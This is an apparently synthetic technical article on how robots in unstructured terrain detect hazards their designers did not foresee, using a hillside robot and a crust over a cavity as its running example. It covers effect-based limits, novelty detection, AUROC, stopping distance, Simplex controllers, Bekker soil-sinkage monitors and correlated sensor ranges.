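# Detecting Unanticipated Hazards at Runtime in Robots That Work in Unstructured Environments

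## What an unknown hazard is and how a robot might notice one

Robots now work in places that nobody arranged for them, such as hillsides, tunnels, private homes and Mars. Before such a robot goes out, its designers list the dangers they expect and give it ways to recognise them. They will miss some dangers, and the robot can only detect those while it operates, from its own sensors.

Suppose a wheeled inspection robot is driving across a hillside at 2 m/s. Its designers considered steep slopes, boulders and mud, but not places where rainwater has washed away the soil underneath and left a dry crust over a cavity. The crust looks like the ground the robot has just crossed, but it can't support the loaded robot, and a wheel breaks through.

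### Hazards, hazard models and monitors

The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". For a robot, that means a condition that can harm people, the robot or its surroundings. The cavity is a hazard even if nobody knows about it.

An unknown hazard is one that is missing from the hazard model of the robot that meets it. A hazard model is the designers' list of hazards, together with how each one arises and how the robot can recognise it. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) describes how engineers turn such a list into runtime checks. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis method that traces losses, such as a death or damaged property, back to the system states and control actions that could cause them. The analysis produces a finite set of hazards, H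 = {H₁, …, Hₙ}, from which the engineers derive safety constraints and design their monitors. A hazard outside H gets no constraint of its own, though a constraint written for something else may happen to catch it.

Runtime monitors are components that check the robot while it operates and raise an alarm or intervene. For a traditional monitor, experts write down safety properties in advance, and the monitor compares measurements with them. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) consider this approach well established where engineers can measure the relevant states and identify and formalise the hazards.

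Both conditions are hard to meet in an unstructured environment, a place that nobody built or arranged for the robot and whose contents and surfaces nobody knows beforehand. Homes and hillsides are both examples. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) contrast the home with a laboratory or a factory floor. People and animals move through a home, and whether the robot's next movement is safe can depend on what is in a cup or what happened ten minutes ago.

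### Unknown to whom?

The robot's designers had not heard of cavities under a crust, but soil scientists have, and they call the process piping. A hazard unknown only to the designers needs a different remedy from one unknown to everyone. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, sorts surprising extreme events into unknown unknowns, unknown knowns (which others know about but the people assessing the risk do not) and events that the assessors judged too improbable to occur. Piping is an unknown known for this robot's designers. If they had known about it but dismissed it as too rare, it would fall into the third category, and the robot would be just as unprepared.

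Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, object to calling all of these "black swans". They would reserve the term for unknown unknowns because they think the wider use leads to poor risk management. In the hillside example, a short consultation with a geologist would have identified piping as a hazard, but consultation can't identify a hazard that nobody has yet recognised. If both are called black swans, a failure to consult an expert can be mistaken for bad luck. Nobody can give a current example of a hazard that no one knows about, which is a serious difficulty for testing.

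A known hazard can also appear in an unfamiliar form. Suppose the hazard model lists holes, and the robot uses a laser scanner to recognise them as places where the ground drops away. If dead leaves fill a hole to the brim, the scanner detects a flat surface and the robot drives a wheel into the hole. Strictly, this is not an unknown hazard, since the model lists holes, but the model's method of recognising them fails here.

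### Three routes to detection

A robot can detect a hazard by measuring its effect on the robot itself. Internal sensors measure tilt, motor current and wheel rotation. The robot can also compute slip, the part of the commanded motion that it does not achieve, by comparing wheel rotation with actual progress. If the wheels turn far enough for 1 m and the robot advances 0.7 m, slip is 30%. Many different hazards produce the same few effects, so designers don't need to know about a particular hazard, such as a cavity, to detect it. They do need to know the normal ranges of tilt, current and slip, and the values at which trouble starts, which they can then write into safety rules on sensor readings. For example, a tilt limit set for steep slopes will also trip when a wheel drops through a crust.

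The weakness is that a robot can infer little about a cause from its effect. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The cause could be a stale position estimate, an unsuitable grasp or late execution. On the hillside, high slip might mean loose gravel, from which the robot can back out, or a wheel hanging in a cavity, where spinning the wheels could break more of the crust. The cause determines which fallback the robot should use after an alarm, such as stopping, backing up, detouring or asking a person. The robot also can't measure an effect until it has begun.

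A robot can also flag whatever looks unfamiliar, which engineers call novelty, anomaly or out-of-distribution detection. This requires records of ordinary, safe operation but no description of any hazard. In *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*, Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2022) treat anything novel as a potential hazard because they have no model of how an unexpected hazard appears. They compare this to neophobia, the avoidance of new things in animals, and recommend it where failure is much worse than avoidance. Their motivating case is a drone that inspects aqueduct tunnels over several kilometres with no link to its operators. In a crash, the operators would lose both the drone and any record of what caused it. They lose some time if the drone turns back at something odd, but they can then look at the images and tell the system to ignore that sight in future if it was harmless.

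Something unfamiliar is not necessarily dangerous, however. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) cites a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling can make its neural network highly uncertain, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to the task. Whether something new matters can also depend on the robot. Screws on a corridor floor may puncture inflated tyres, as Mantegazza and colleagues note, but they don't affect a drone.

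A detector of unfamiliar input can also miss something new that shares its texture or shape with familiar things, such as the crust on the hillside, which looks like any dry ground. Dario and colleagues call unfamiliar input at best a rough proxy for a learned model's mistakes, since the model may handle some unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. Those mistakes are only sometimes hazardous, so unfamiliar input is an indirect sign of a hazard.

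The remaining way to notice an unknown hazard is to infer danger from what the scene means. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a blanket on a space heater and an uncut blueberry in the hand of a one-year-old, and they hold that nobody could list every constraint needed to prevent such hazards. A robot that infers danger relies instead on general knowledge of the world, which in current systems usually comes from a vision-language model, a neural network trained on large collections of images and text.

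Tsai and colleagues describe a case where this route has a clear advantage. A robot must move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. The arm's path is free of collisions, but moving the lamp drags the pitcher to the floor. A detector that checks objects one by one for novelty would flag nothing, because the lamp and the pitcher are both familiar. The hazard comes from the cord being caught on the handle, so the robot has to understand what will happen to the pitcher when the lamp moves.

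Inference cannot supply information that the sensors never delivered. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot without a sense of smell cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it, and Gao and colleagues that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction or contact uncertain. An image can also leave the strength of a crust on the ground uncertain. A robot could learn something about that strength by slowing down and pressing on the ground with one wheel, much as a small push reveals how an object responds to force.

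Inference from general knowledge can in principle identify hazards that experts know about but the designers missed. For example, a model that has learned what geologists write about piping might react to a line of sunken patches upslope. Inference helps much less with hazards that nobody has described, because the model can only reason about them by analogy. To notice those, the robot depends mostly on detecting their effects or recognizing that a situation is unfamiliar, neither of which requires anyone to have understood the danger first.

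### False alarms, misses and AUROC

Most detectors output a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A detector can raise a false alarm when there is no hazard, or miss a hazard by raising no alarm. Suppose a detector scores nine stretches of hillside. The four hazardous stretches get 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five safe ones get 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Alarm if the score exceeds | Misses (of 4 hazardous) | False alarms (of 5 safe) |
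|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3 |

No threshold removes both kinds of error, because one safe stretch scores higher than three hazardous ones. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of hazards caught against the share of safe cases that set off an alarm, as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank safe cases as more dangerous than hazardous ones.

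Pairing each of the four hazardous stretches with each of the five safe ones gives 20 pairs. The hazardous stretch that scored 0.9 outscores all five safe ones, those that scored 0.7 and 0.6 outscore four each, and the one that scored 0.3 outscores two. The hazardous stretch therefore has the higher score in 15 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

Another detector might score the hazardous stretches 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.05, and the safe ones 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. It also ranks the hazardous stretch higher in 15 of the 20 pairs. But it can catch the stretch scored 0.05 only by raising an alarm on every stretch, while the original detector catches all four hazards with three false alarms. Detectors with equal AUROCs can therefore carry quite different risks. Hodge and colleagues prioritize few misses over a high AUROC in safety-critical uses, but warn that too many false alarms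 slow the system down and lead its operators to distrust it.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare hazards are. If one stretch in a thousand is hazardous and the detector raises a false alarm on one safe stretch in five, the robot makes about 200 unnecessary stops per thousand stretches and may still miss the hazardous one.

Reports from real robots often give plain counts instead. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor that detected 15 of 18 failures in 40 real-world trials of packing reels, with no false triggers of its recovery routine. These counts come from one threshold on one task, so they don't show how misses and false alarms would trade off at other thresholds or on other tasks.

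### Stopping distance and lead time

An alarm is only useful if the robot can still act on it. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, a robot travels

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

between the alarm and standstill. For the hillside robot at 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 2 m/s², this comes to 0.6 m + 1.0 m = 1.6 m.

Lead time is the time between an alarm and the moment when harm can no longer be avoided. For this robot, that moment comes 1.0 m before the edge of the crust, the last point where full braking can stop it in time. An alarm 3 m before the edge gives a lead time of 1 s, more than the 0.3 s the reaction takes. An alarm at 1.6 m gives exactly 0.3 s. At 1.2 m the lead time is only 0.1 s, so the robot rolls onto the crust at about 1.3 m/s with its brakes on.

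Tilt and slip change only once a wheel is on the bad ground, so the robot may travel another 1.6 m into it after the alarm. That may be acceptable where the wheels sink slowly, but disastrous where the ground gives way at once. A camera can give warning metres ahead, but its images take time to process. *RoboMonitor* needs roughly 180–200 ms for each window of observations. A robot moving at 2 m/s would travel up to 0.4 m during a check of that length, leaving about 0.1 s of the 0.3 s for everything else. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on novelty detection report running times, and even fewer report the worst case.

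The braking figure is also an assumption, and the hazard itself may make it wrong. If loose soil halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2.6 m to stop. Tsai and colleagues state that, in general, a safe response requires enough information, time and control, and that late detection can remove the last chance to respond safely. Speed is the variable that designers control most directly. At 1 m/s, with the original deceleration, the stopping distance falls to 0.55 m.

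### Why the kind of evidence matters

Anyone who builds a test for "unknown" hazards has already thought of the hazards in it. Mantegazza and colleagues trained their detectors only on normal images, so every hazard in the test was new to the detectors. But the researchers had chosen the hazards, including dust, wet ceilings and hanging roots in tunnels, and used their own judgement to decide which frames were anomalous. They included roots because roots cause drones to crash in real aqueducts. In Aven's terms, these hazards are at most unknown knowns, because the researchers already knew about them.

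*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses "unknown" with the same ambiguity. It presents a monitor called Sentinel, which is given only successful runs and a description of the task, and reportedly detects over 97% of "unknown failures" in simulated and real tasks. These failures were unknown to the monitor, but someone had to recognise each one as a failure to calculate that percentage.

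Such tests are useful because if a detector misses hazards its testers could think of, there is little reason to expect it to catch others. But the tests cannot establish how well a score predicts performance on hazards the testers did not think of. Hodge and colleagues observe that measured performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar samples the testers choose, so any score partly reflects what the testers were able to imagine.

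ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* explains that ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, requires proof that a driving function behaves safely in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting unknown, unsafe ones is sufficiently low. That likelihood cannot be measured from a hand-picked set of hazards, because such a set does not show how often unknown hazards occur.

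Driving robots around until something surprising happens would better test whether they notice unknown hazards, but Sinha and colleagues note that real-world safety testing is slow, costly and unsafe. This pushes evaluation towards question sets and simulators, where people choose or generate the hazards beforehand. Recorded images can show whether a detector tells apart the cases that somebody selected. Testing whether the alarm comes early enough for the robot to stop requires a moving robot, and usually an obstacle that somebody put there. Records from robots in service, including the Mars rovers, contain hazards that no tester placed, but only those that someone noticed and wrote down.

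## How sensor-based safety rules work

Many hazards have the same few effects, so a rule that stops a robot at 20° of tilt covers holes, logs and landslips. Designers still have to list the effects, but only a few matter for a wheeled robot: it can tip over, sink, get stuck, hit something or stop following commands.

Such a rule protects the robot only if a sensor responds to the hazard, the response comes early enough, and the robot has a safe action to take. A robot without a gas sensor won't detect methane in a tunnel. At the edge of a gully, a robot's tilt may not pass 20° until it is already going over. On a sliding slope, stopping doesn't help even when the alarm is correct, because the robot will slide along with the ground.

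### Limits, rates of change and timeouts

The simplest rule is a fixed limit, which raises an alarm if x > x_max. Even here the choice of x takes some thought. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, describe driving data from NASA's Perseverance rover, which computes its tilt on board from roll (how far it leans sideways) and pitch (how far its nose points up or down):

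tilt = arccos(cos roll · cos pitch)

A robot with 15° of roll and 18° of pitch has a tilt of 23.3°, because the cosine of the tilt is the product of the cosines of roll and pitch (0.966 × 0.951 = 0.919). The robot would keep driving if it had separate 20° limits on roll and pitch, but it would stop if it had a 20° limit on tilt.

A rule can also limit how fast a reading changes:

|x(t) − x(t − Δ)| / Δ > r_max

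If a robot's tilt goes from 4° to 12° in 0.2 s, it is rising at 40° per second. A rule that limits this rate can trip while the tilt is still well under a 20° limit, which gives the robot some extra time to respond. But the rule may also trip when a wheel bounces over a stone, and it amplifies sensor noise. If two readings are each off by 0.5° in opposite directions, they add an error of 5° per second when they are 0.2 s apart and 50° per second when they are 0.02 s apart.

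Designers can suppress brief spikes by requiring a condition to hold for some time T before the alarm, which delays every genuine alarm by at least T. A timeout trips if t − t_last > T, where t_last is the time of the latest message from a sensor or program. A robot whose laser scanner has stopped sending data should stop whether the cause is a loose cable, a crashed driver program or wiring chewed by an animal. A timeout does not detect a scanner that keeps sending the same old scan.

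### Agreement between sensors

When a robot has two estimates, a and b, of the same quantity, it can raise an alarm if |a − b| > ε. Slip is a comparison of this kind. Wheel odometry estimates the robot's position by counting wheel rotations, and visual odometry estimates it by tracking features from one camera image to the next. Chiu and colleagues give the formula

slip = ‖p_wheel − p_visual‖ / d_wheel

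where p_wheel and p_visual are the two position estimates and d_wheel is the distance according to the wheels. If the wheels turn far enough for 1.0 m in a straight line and the rover advances 0.4 m, slip is (1.0 − 0.4)/1.0 = 0.6. Because the formula compares positions, it also registers sideways motion. A robot that advances the full 1.0 m but slides 0.3 m across its path has a slip of 0.3.

Chiu and colleagues point out that ground with safe-looking geometry can still cause heavy slip, so a slip rule covers hazards that a map of slopes and boulders leaves out. But a disagreement between wheel and visual odometry doesn't show which estimate is wrong. On smooth sand with nothing for the camera to track, visual odometry may fail and indicate slip when the wheels are gripping well.

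Designers can also check a learned model by testing whether its output agrees with other sensor data. *A ROS Adapter for RTLola* (2025) describes a monitor on an unmanned aircraft that compares a neural network's detections of people near the landing site with objects in laser depth images to reduce false detections. However, if the laser fails to pick up a person, the monitor may discard a correct detection.

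### Treating unseen space as occupied

All of these rules need a sensor reading, or at least the expectation of one. A robot about to turn a corner in a tunnel has no reading of the space beyond it, and the cautious rule is to treat that space as full of obstacles. *SEAMLiS* (2026), which concerns exploration by teams of robots, divides each robot's map into known-free, known-occupied and unknown regions. Under the cautious rule, a robot enters only known-free space and always keeps enough of it ahead to stop in.

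This makes the robot's speed depend on how far it can see. The hillside robot of the previous section, with its 0.3 s reaction time and braking at 2 m/s², could drive at up to 2.9 m/s with 3 m of known-free ground ahead. If a bend cuts that distance to 1 m, the limit falls to 1.5 m/s. The robot doesn't need to identify what is round the bend, so the rule covers any stationary obstacle, including kinds its designers never anticipated.

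Planners apply the rule in different ways. The robot in *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) plans only through known-free space, and when it can't see its goal, it heads for an intermediate point on the boundary of that space. It also avoids every state that would make a collision unavoidable. *Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Control Barrier Functions for Safety* (2023) treats the edge of the robot's view as an obstacle. For a robot with a 100° field of view, the method samples points along the view's boundary and draws an ellipse from each one out to the sensor's maximum range. The controller then combines these ellipses with the ones it builds around real obstacles.

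These rules protect the robot only if the space it labels "free" really is free. *SEAMLiS* assumes that the robot classifies free and occupied space correctly, within stated margins, wherever it has looked, and the assurance in *Perceive With Confidence* covers only objects inside the field of view. Under these assumptions, the robot may avoid an open hole even without a hole detector, because a low scanner often can't see the bottom, so the hole stays unknown and the robot keeps out. The dry crust over a cavity is more dangerous because the scanner gets a clean return from it and the map marks it as free.

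### Writing rules apart from the main program

The software that enforces such rules has to keep working when the rest of the robot's software fails. *Towards Rule-Based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (Adam, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) proposes writing the rules separately from the main program, in a small language named RuBaSS. A compiler turns the rules into a monitor for ROS (the Robot Operating System), a common framework in which programs exchange messages over named channels. A rule can refer to the content of messages, how often they arrive, whether a program is running, and how much processor time and memory it uses.

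Their example is a rule for a wheel that does not respond. If the commanded speed exceeds 0.02 m/s in either direction while the wheel's encoder, which measures rotation, reads zero for 0.4 s, the drive counts as erratic. If it stays erratic for 1 s, the robot stops. The rule covers a dead encoder, a burnt-out motor and a wheel wedged against a root without naming any of them. It does not cover a wheel spinning in loose sand, because the encoder still registers rotation. The robot needs the slip rule to detect that.

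Adam and colleagues took their rules from the risk assessment for commercial robots, among them a grass cutter and a machine that feeds mink. They tested the rules on the Frobit, a small wheeled robot, by interrupting encoder lines and forcing motors to full speed, running each fault ten times. The robot stopped every time, but often late. For a fault in the right encoder, the waiting times in the rule add up to 1.4 s, but the stop command came after 2.07 s on average and 2.66 s at worst. The interrupted line produced noise, and any change in the reading restarted the timer. At 2 m/s, a robot travels about 4 m in 2.07 s, before it starts to brake.

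The delay was much longer in a simulated robot whose controller kept correcting an excessive spin. A rule that required 0.7 s of continuous violation took 8.15 s on average to trip. When the researchers cut the required time to 0.2 s, the average fell to 0.17 s, slightly under the nominal 0.2 s because the messages were not synchronised. Such delays matter for unlisted hazards because nobody has studied what their readings look like. A wheel that alternately grips and slips could keep resetting the timer on a rule that would have caught steady slip at once.

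These experiments show that the generated monitor enforces its rules, with measurable delays, but not that the list of rules is complete. *Rule-based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (2016), the fuller journal version, presents the separate rule file mainly as a help to certification, since an assessor can read it without reading the whole program. ros-rvft, an online set of guidelines for robot software, notes the drawback that engineers can check only properties the language can express.

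Because a monitor that stopped the robot whenever there was any doubt would be safe but useless, LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* requires a set of rules to be permissive as well as safe, so a mobile robot must always be able to return to a state in which it moves. The laboratory's method, SMOF, starts from a hazard analysis and a condition that must never be broken. It then adds a margin so that the monitor acts in "warning states" before the robot reaches catastrophic ones (Masson, 2016, *SMOF*). If a robot overturns at 35°, for example, the warning states might begin at 25°.

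*ROSSMARie* extends DeROS, the successor to RuBaSS, so that a stopped robot can resume once it no longer violates a rule. Rizwan (2025), in *Safety and Reliability for Autonomous Robots in Dynamic Environments*, combines ROSSMARie with work on early error detection and adaptive recovery. Automatic resumption makes sense when the robot stopped for a person who has since walked past. It is riskier when the robot stopped because a wheel was slipping. Stopping ends the slip, and so the violation, even if the wheel is still in a hole, and a robot that then resumes will spin the wheel there again.

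### Deriving rules from a hazard analysis

A rule language does not determine which rules to write. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* derives them from the hazard analysis described earlier, which it applies to a simulated emergency-braking system for a car. One loss is death or injury in a collision, and the corresponding hazard is being too close to whatever is ahead. The engineers look for unsafe control actions that could cause this hazard, such as failing to brake when a collision is imminent. They then look for the causes of each action in the sensor data, the communication between components and the control algorithm. Data, network and functional monitors watch for these causes where they arise.

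Monitoring causes can give earlier warning than monitoring effects. A network monitor can flag a delayed radar message before the car has come too close to anything, while a rule on distance must wait until the gap has shrunk. But the designers have to anticipate the delayed message, so monitoring causes gives up some of the coverage that rules about effects provide. A robot in unstructured surroundings probably needs both kinds of monitor.

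The analysis also requires engineers to write down the context in which an action is safe. In the paper's example, braking that prevents a collision on a normal road comes too late on snow. Each context includes assumptions about the road and the car, and a broken assumption can itself be a causal factor. The engineers simulate the hazard scenarios and inject faults to find where safe behaviour becomes unsafe. The result is a traceable chain from each monitor back to a loss, which the functional-safety standards IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 call for.

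### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex design addresses the problem that a robot's best controller may be too complicated to verify. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes how engineers pair this advanced controller with a simple baseline controller whose behaviour they have certified in advance. A decision module, also certified, monitors the robot and switches control to the baseline before the robot can leave its safe region. This is meant to keep the robot safe even if the advanced controller is, for example, a neural network with many bugs.

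For that to work, the decision module must switch while the baseline can still rescue the robot. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing and Limited Information*, call a state recoverable if the baseline controller, starting from it, can keep the robot safe. If the module decides not to switch, the robot must stay in recoverable states for the whole interval Δt until the next decision, whatever the advanced controller does. Their baseline simply brakes as hard as it can, and they check the condition in four steps:

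1. Find every position the robot could reach within Δt.
2. Enlarge that region by the braking distance, and by a further allowance if obstacles can move.
3. From the sensor readings, find every point nearby where an obstacle might be.
4. Switch to the baseline controller if any such point lies inside the enlarged region.

The simplest version assumes the robot can turn instantly in any direction, so the reachable region is a disc of radius v_max·Δt. The hillside robot has a top speed of 2 m/s and makes a decision every 0.1 s. The method adds its 0.3 s reaction time to that interval, so Δt is 0.4 s and the disc has a radius of 0.8 m. Braking distance adds another 1.0 m, which extends the radius to 1.8 m. With a scanner range of 3 m, Δt could be at most 1 s, because the robot would travel 2 m in that time and need the remaining 1 m to brake.

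This proof is distinctive because it covers robots with blind spots. Cheap robots often carry a few narrow distance sensors with gaps between them, and a thin obstacle can fit in a gap. Phan and colleagues assume that obstacles are polyhedral (flat-sided), with a minimum edge length and a minimum corner angle, so the monitor can work out where an obstacle could lie undetected between two beams. They suggest automated warehouses as a suitable setting because the shapes of the racks and pallets are known. A strand of fence wire on a hillside would violate the assumption.

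The proof's guarantee depends on how much the designers know about moving obstacles. With no information about movement, they can prove that the robot avoids stationary obstacles. If they know the obstacles' maximum speed, they can prove passive safety, meaning that the robot will be standing still if a collision occurs. To prove that the robot also leaves obstacles enough room to stop, they need limits on the obstacles' reaction time and braking power. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) accounts for moving obstacles and for sensor and actuator errors, and proves that collisions can never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model".

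Proofs like these cover some hazards that nobody foresaw. A fallen rock and an abandoned suitcase are both sets of obstacle points, so the theorem applies to them as long as they have the assumed shapes. A crust over a cavity is not a set of obstacle points, so a robot could meet the theorem's conditions and still fall through the ground.

The 2017 paper goes beyond collisions and proves that a small rover never runs out of power. When the battery falls below a threshold, the rover returns to the last power station it visited. The proof relies on the navigation software meeting a contract that the trip back never takes more energy than the rover has used since leaving that station. This is reasonable on a level floor, but a robot that has driven downhill from its station will need more energy to climb back, so the contract would fail unless the designers had allowed for the slope.

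### A monitor based on soil mechanics

A rule can also act on a prediction of what the ground will do. Naik, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs*, predict how far a wheel will sink before the vehicle gets there. They use a relation from the engineer M. G. Bekker, whose work on vehicles and soft ground dates from the 1960s:

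p = (k_c/b + k_φ) · zⁿ

Here p is the pressure under the wheel, b is the width of the contact area, z is the sinkage, and k_c, k_φ and n are constants of the soil. Solving for z gives the predicted sinkage. The constants change with moisture and compaction, so the monitor varies each one by a fraction δ in either direction and uses the largest predicted sinkage.

Their constants for loose dune sand are k_c = 2,000, k_φ = 500,000 and n = 1.2. For an assumed pressure of 20 kPa and a contact width of 0.2 m, the formula gives a sinkage of 6.7 cm. In the worst case for δ = 0.20, k_c and k_φ are 20% lower and n is 20% higher. The predicted sinkage is then 12.3 cm, so the monitor has to allow for almost twice as much sinkage.

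The monitor checks every map cell within sensor range against a sinkage limit and a slope limit, which is there to prevent rollover. If any cell exceeds a limit, the vehicle slows to 2 m/s, even if its path does not cross that cell, and it speeds up again only after ten consecutive updates with no cell over a limit. The monitor also pads the unsafe area with enough room for the vehicle to turn away. If the sensing window is too small for this padding, the vehicle halts. If the path crosses the padded area, the planner must find another route before the vehicle reaches it, or the vehicle stops at the last safe cell. For example, if a vehicle travelling at 5 m/s brakes to 2 m/s at 3 m/s² with the padded area 10 m ahead, it reaches the area after 4.25 s, so the planner has 4.25 s minus the computing delay to find another route.

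Naik and colleagues tested the monitor on ten randomly generated maps, each 100 m × 100 m, and averaged the results. A violation means the vehicle entered high-cost terrain.

| Margin δ | Violations | Interventions | Path length (m) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 12 | 0 | 125 | 25.0 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 2 | 130 | 27.6 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 4 | 135 | 30.8 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 6 | 142 | 34.9 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 9 | 148 | 39.5 |
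| 0.25 | 0 | 12 | 156 | 45.8 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 15 | 165 | 52.3 |

Even the smallest margin removes more than half of the violations and adds only about 10% to the journey time. Removing the last few lengthens the journey much more, and at δ = 0.30 it takes more than twice as long as without the monitor. Naik and colleagues prefer δ = 0.20, which leaves one violation. The vehicle never had to halt in these trials, so they set up a separate case to demonstrate the stopping logic.

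### When the soil model is wrong

The simulation can't show what happens if Bekker's relation or the table of soil constants is wrong for the ground. The simulated terrain uses the same soil table as the monitor, the vehicle receives the true soil type of each cell once that cell is within range, and the elevation map has no errors. Naik and colleagues leave trials on a real vehicle to future work.

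Mislabelled soil is the milder problem. Suppose the map labels loose dune sand as loam. For loam, the formula predicts that the same wheel would sink 1.1 cm, or 4.1 cm with the widest margin in the trials (δ = 0.30). In the sand, the wheel would sink 6.7 cm even at the soil's nominal values. The margin is too small because it covers variation within one kind of soil, not the difference between two kinds.

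The form of Bekker's equation is wrong for a crust over a cavity. The equation assumes that the soil's resistance rises smoothly as the wheel sinks, but a crust holds until it breaks and then offers almost no resistance. If the map labels the crust as loam, the monitor still allows for at most 4.1 cm of sinkage, while the wheel drops to the bottom of the cavity. Raising δ further would mainly make the vehicle avoid good ground, because nothing in the equation distinguishes a crust from solid loam.

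While driving, a robot can check the assumptions that its safety proof depends on. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Arnsberger et al., 2016) applies this approach to a simulated delivery robot whose proof assumes a maximum speed for obstacles. In the paper's illustration, the assumed limit is 0.2, and the proof holds while real obstacles stay below 0.15. When one reaches 0.25, a runtime monitor detects that the assumption has failed and puts the robot into a safe state. The paper also describes ModelPlex, an earlier method that derives monitors from the model behind a proof and checks whether the real system behaves as the model predicts.

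For soil, the equivalent rule would compare predicted sinkage with measured sinkage and raise an alarm if they differ by more than ε. Naik and colleagues propose such a comparison for calibrating their model, and it could also run on board as an agreement rule. If the model predicts 1 cm of sinkage and the robot sinks 5 cm, the model is wrong at that spot. The comparison doesn't show why, but the robot may still be able to back out. On the crust, the comparison gives no warning because the measured sinkage matches the prediction until the crust breaks.

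## Where hand-set normal ranges break down

A safety rule needs a numerical limit, such as a maximum tilt of 20°. Engineers often choose these limits by hand, one signal at a time, from data sheets or a few test drives. A normal range that suits its signal well can still miss hazards or stop the robot when nothing is wrong.

### Readings that vary together

Suppose the hillside robot has one drive motor on each side, and an engineer records both currents during safe driving on gentle ground. Each current averages 5 A with a standard deviation of 1 A. The two tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, because a climb or a soft patch loads both sides. The engineer sets each motor's normal range to three standard deviations either side of the mean, or 2–8 A.

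Later the left motor draws 7 A and the right one 3 A. Both readings are within range, but the combination is very unusual. The difference between the currents has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.9) = 0.45 A, so a difference of 4 A is about nine standard deviations from normal. The right wheel may be spinning freely over a hole while the left one carries the load.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of readings lies from the average, allowing for correlation. For two standardised signals a and b (each expressed in standard deviations from its mean) with correlation ρ, it is

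d = √[(a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)]

The currents above correspond to (+2, −2), which gives d = √(15.2/0.19) = 8.9. On a steady climb, both motors might draw 7 A, which corresponds to (+2, +2) and gives d = √(0.8/0.19) = 2.05. A limit of 3.44 on d would flag the first pair and pass the second. If the readings follow a normal distribution, this limit flags 0.27% of safe readings, the same share as a ±3 range on one signal.

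This only works while the correlation stays the same. In a tight turn the outer motor can draw far more current than the inner one, so (+2, −2) may be safe. The number of correlations also grows quickly with the number of signals. Twenty signals have 190, which is too many to set by hand, so the values have to come from records of safe driving.

### Readings that depend on context

A single signal can also mean different things in different places. To drive at constant speed, a robot of mass m on a slope of angle θ needs a force of

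F = mg(sin θ + c·cos θ)

where c is the rolling resistance of the ground. A 50 kg robot on firm soil with c = 0.05 needs 25 N on the flat and 151 N up a 15° slope. Motor current is roughly proportional to this force, so the climb takes about six times the current. If the designers set one current limit high enough for the climb, a length of fence wire around an axle could triple the drag on flat ground without tripping it.

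A better rule uses the measured slope to predict the force, and raises an alarm if the actual force exceeds the prediction by, say, 30 N. The wire adds 49 N on the flat and 47 N on the slope, so the same limit detects it in both places. But this rule depends on c, which might be 0.2 in soft sand. The robot would then need 98 N on flat ground where the rule predicts 25 N, so the rule would raise an alarm on every patch of soft sand until the designers added soil type to the prediction.

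Each correction covers one more context that somebody thought of. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) note that a robot may need to drive differently in a crowded hallway than in an empty one, or in an emergency than in normal operation. They argue that designers can't write precise rules in advance for contexts they don't know about. A missing context is less dangerous than a missing hazard if it only causes false alarms, but it can also hide a hazard, as the climb hides the wire.

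The contexts can also change after the designers have set the ranges. Hodge and colleagues list causes such as a sensor mounting that wears and vibrates more, and rain heavier than the maximum anticipated at design time. Somebody then has to revise the ranges. In *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018), several of whom worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made this complaint about spacecraft monitoring there and elsewhere. They wrote that existing systems covered only some types of anomaly and often needed costly expert knowledge to develop and maintain.

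### False alarms from many checks

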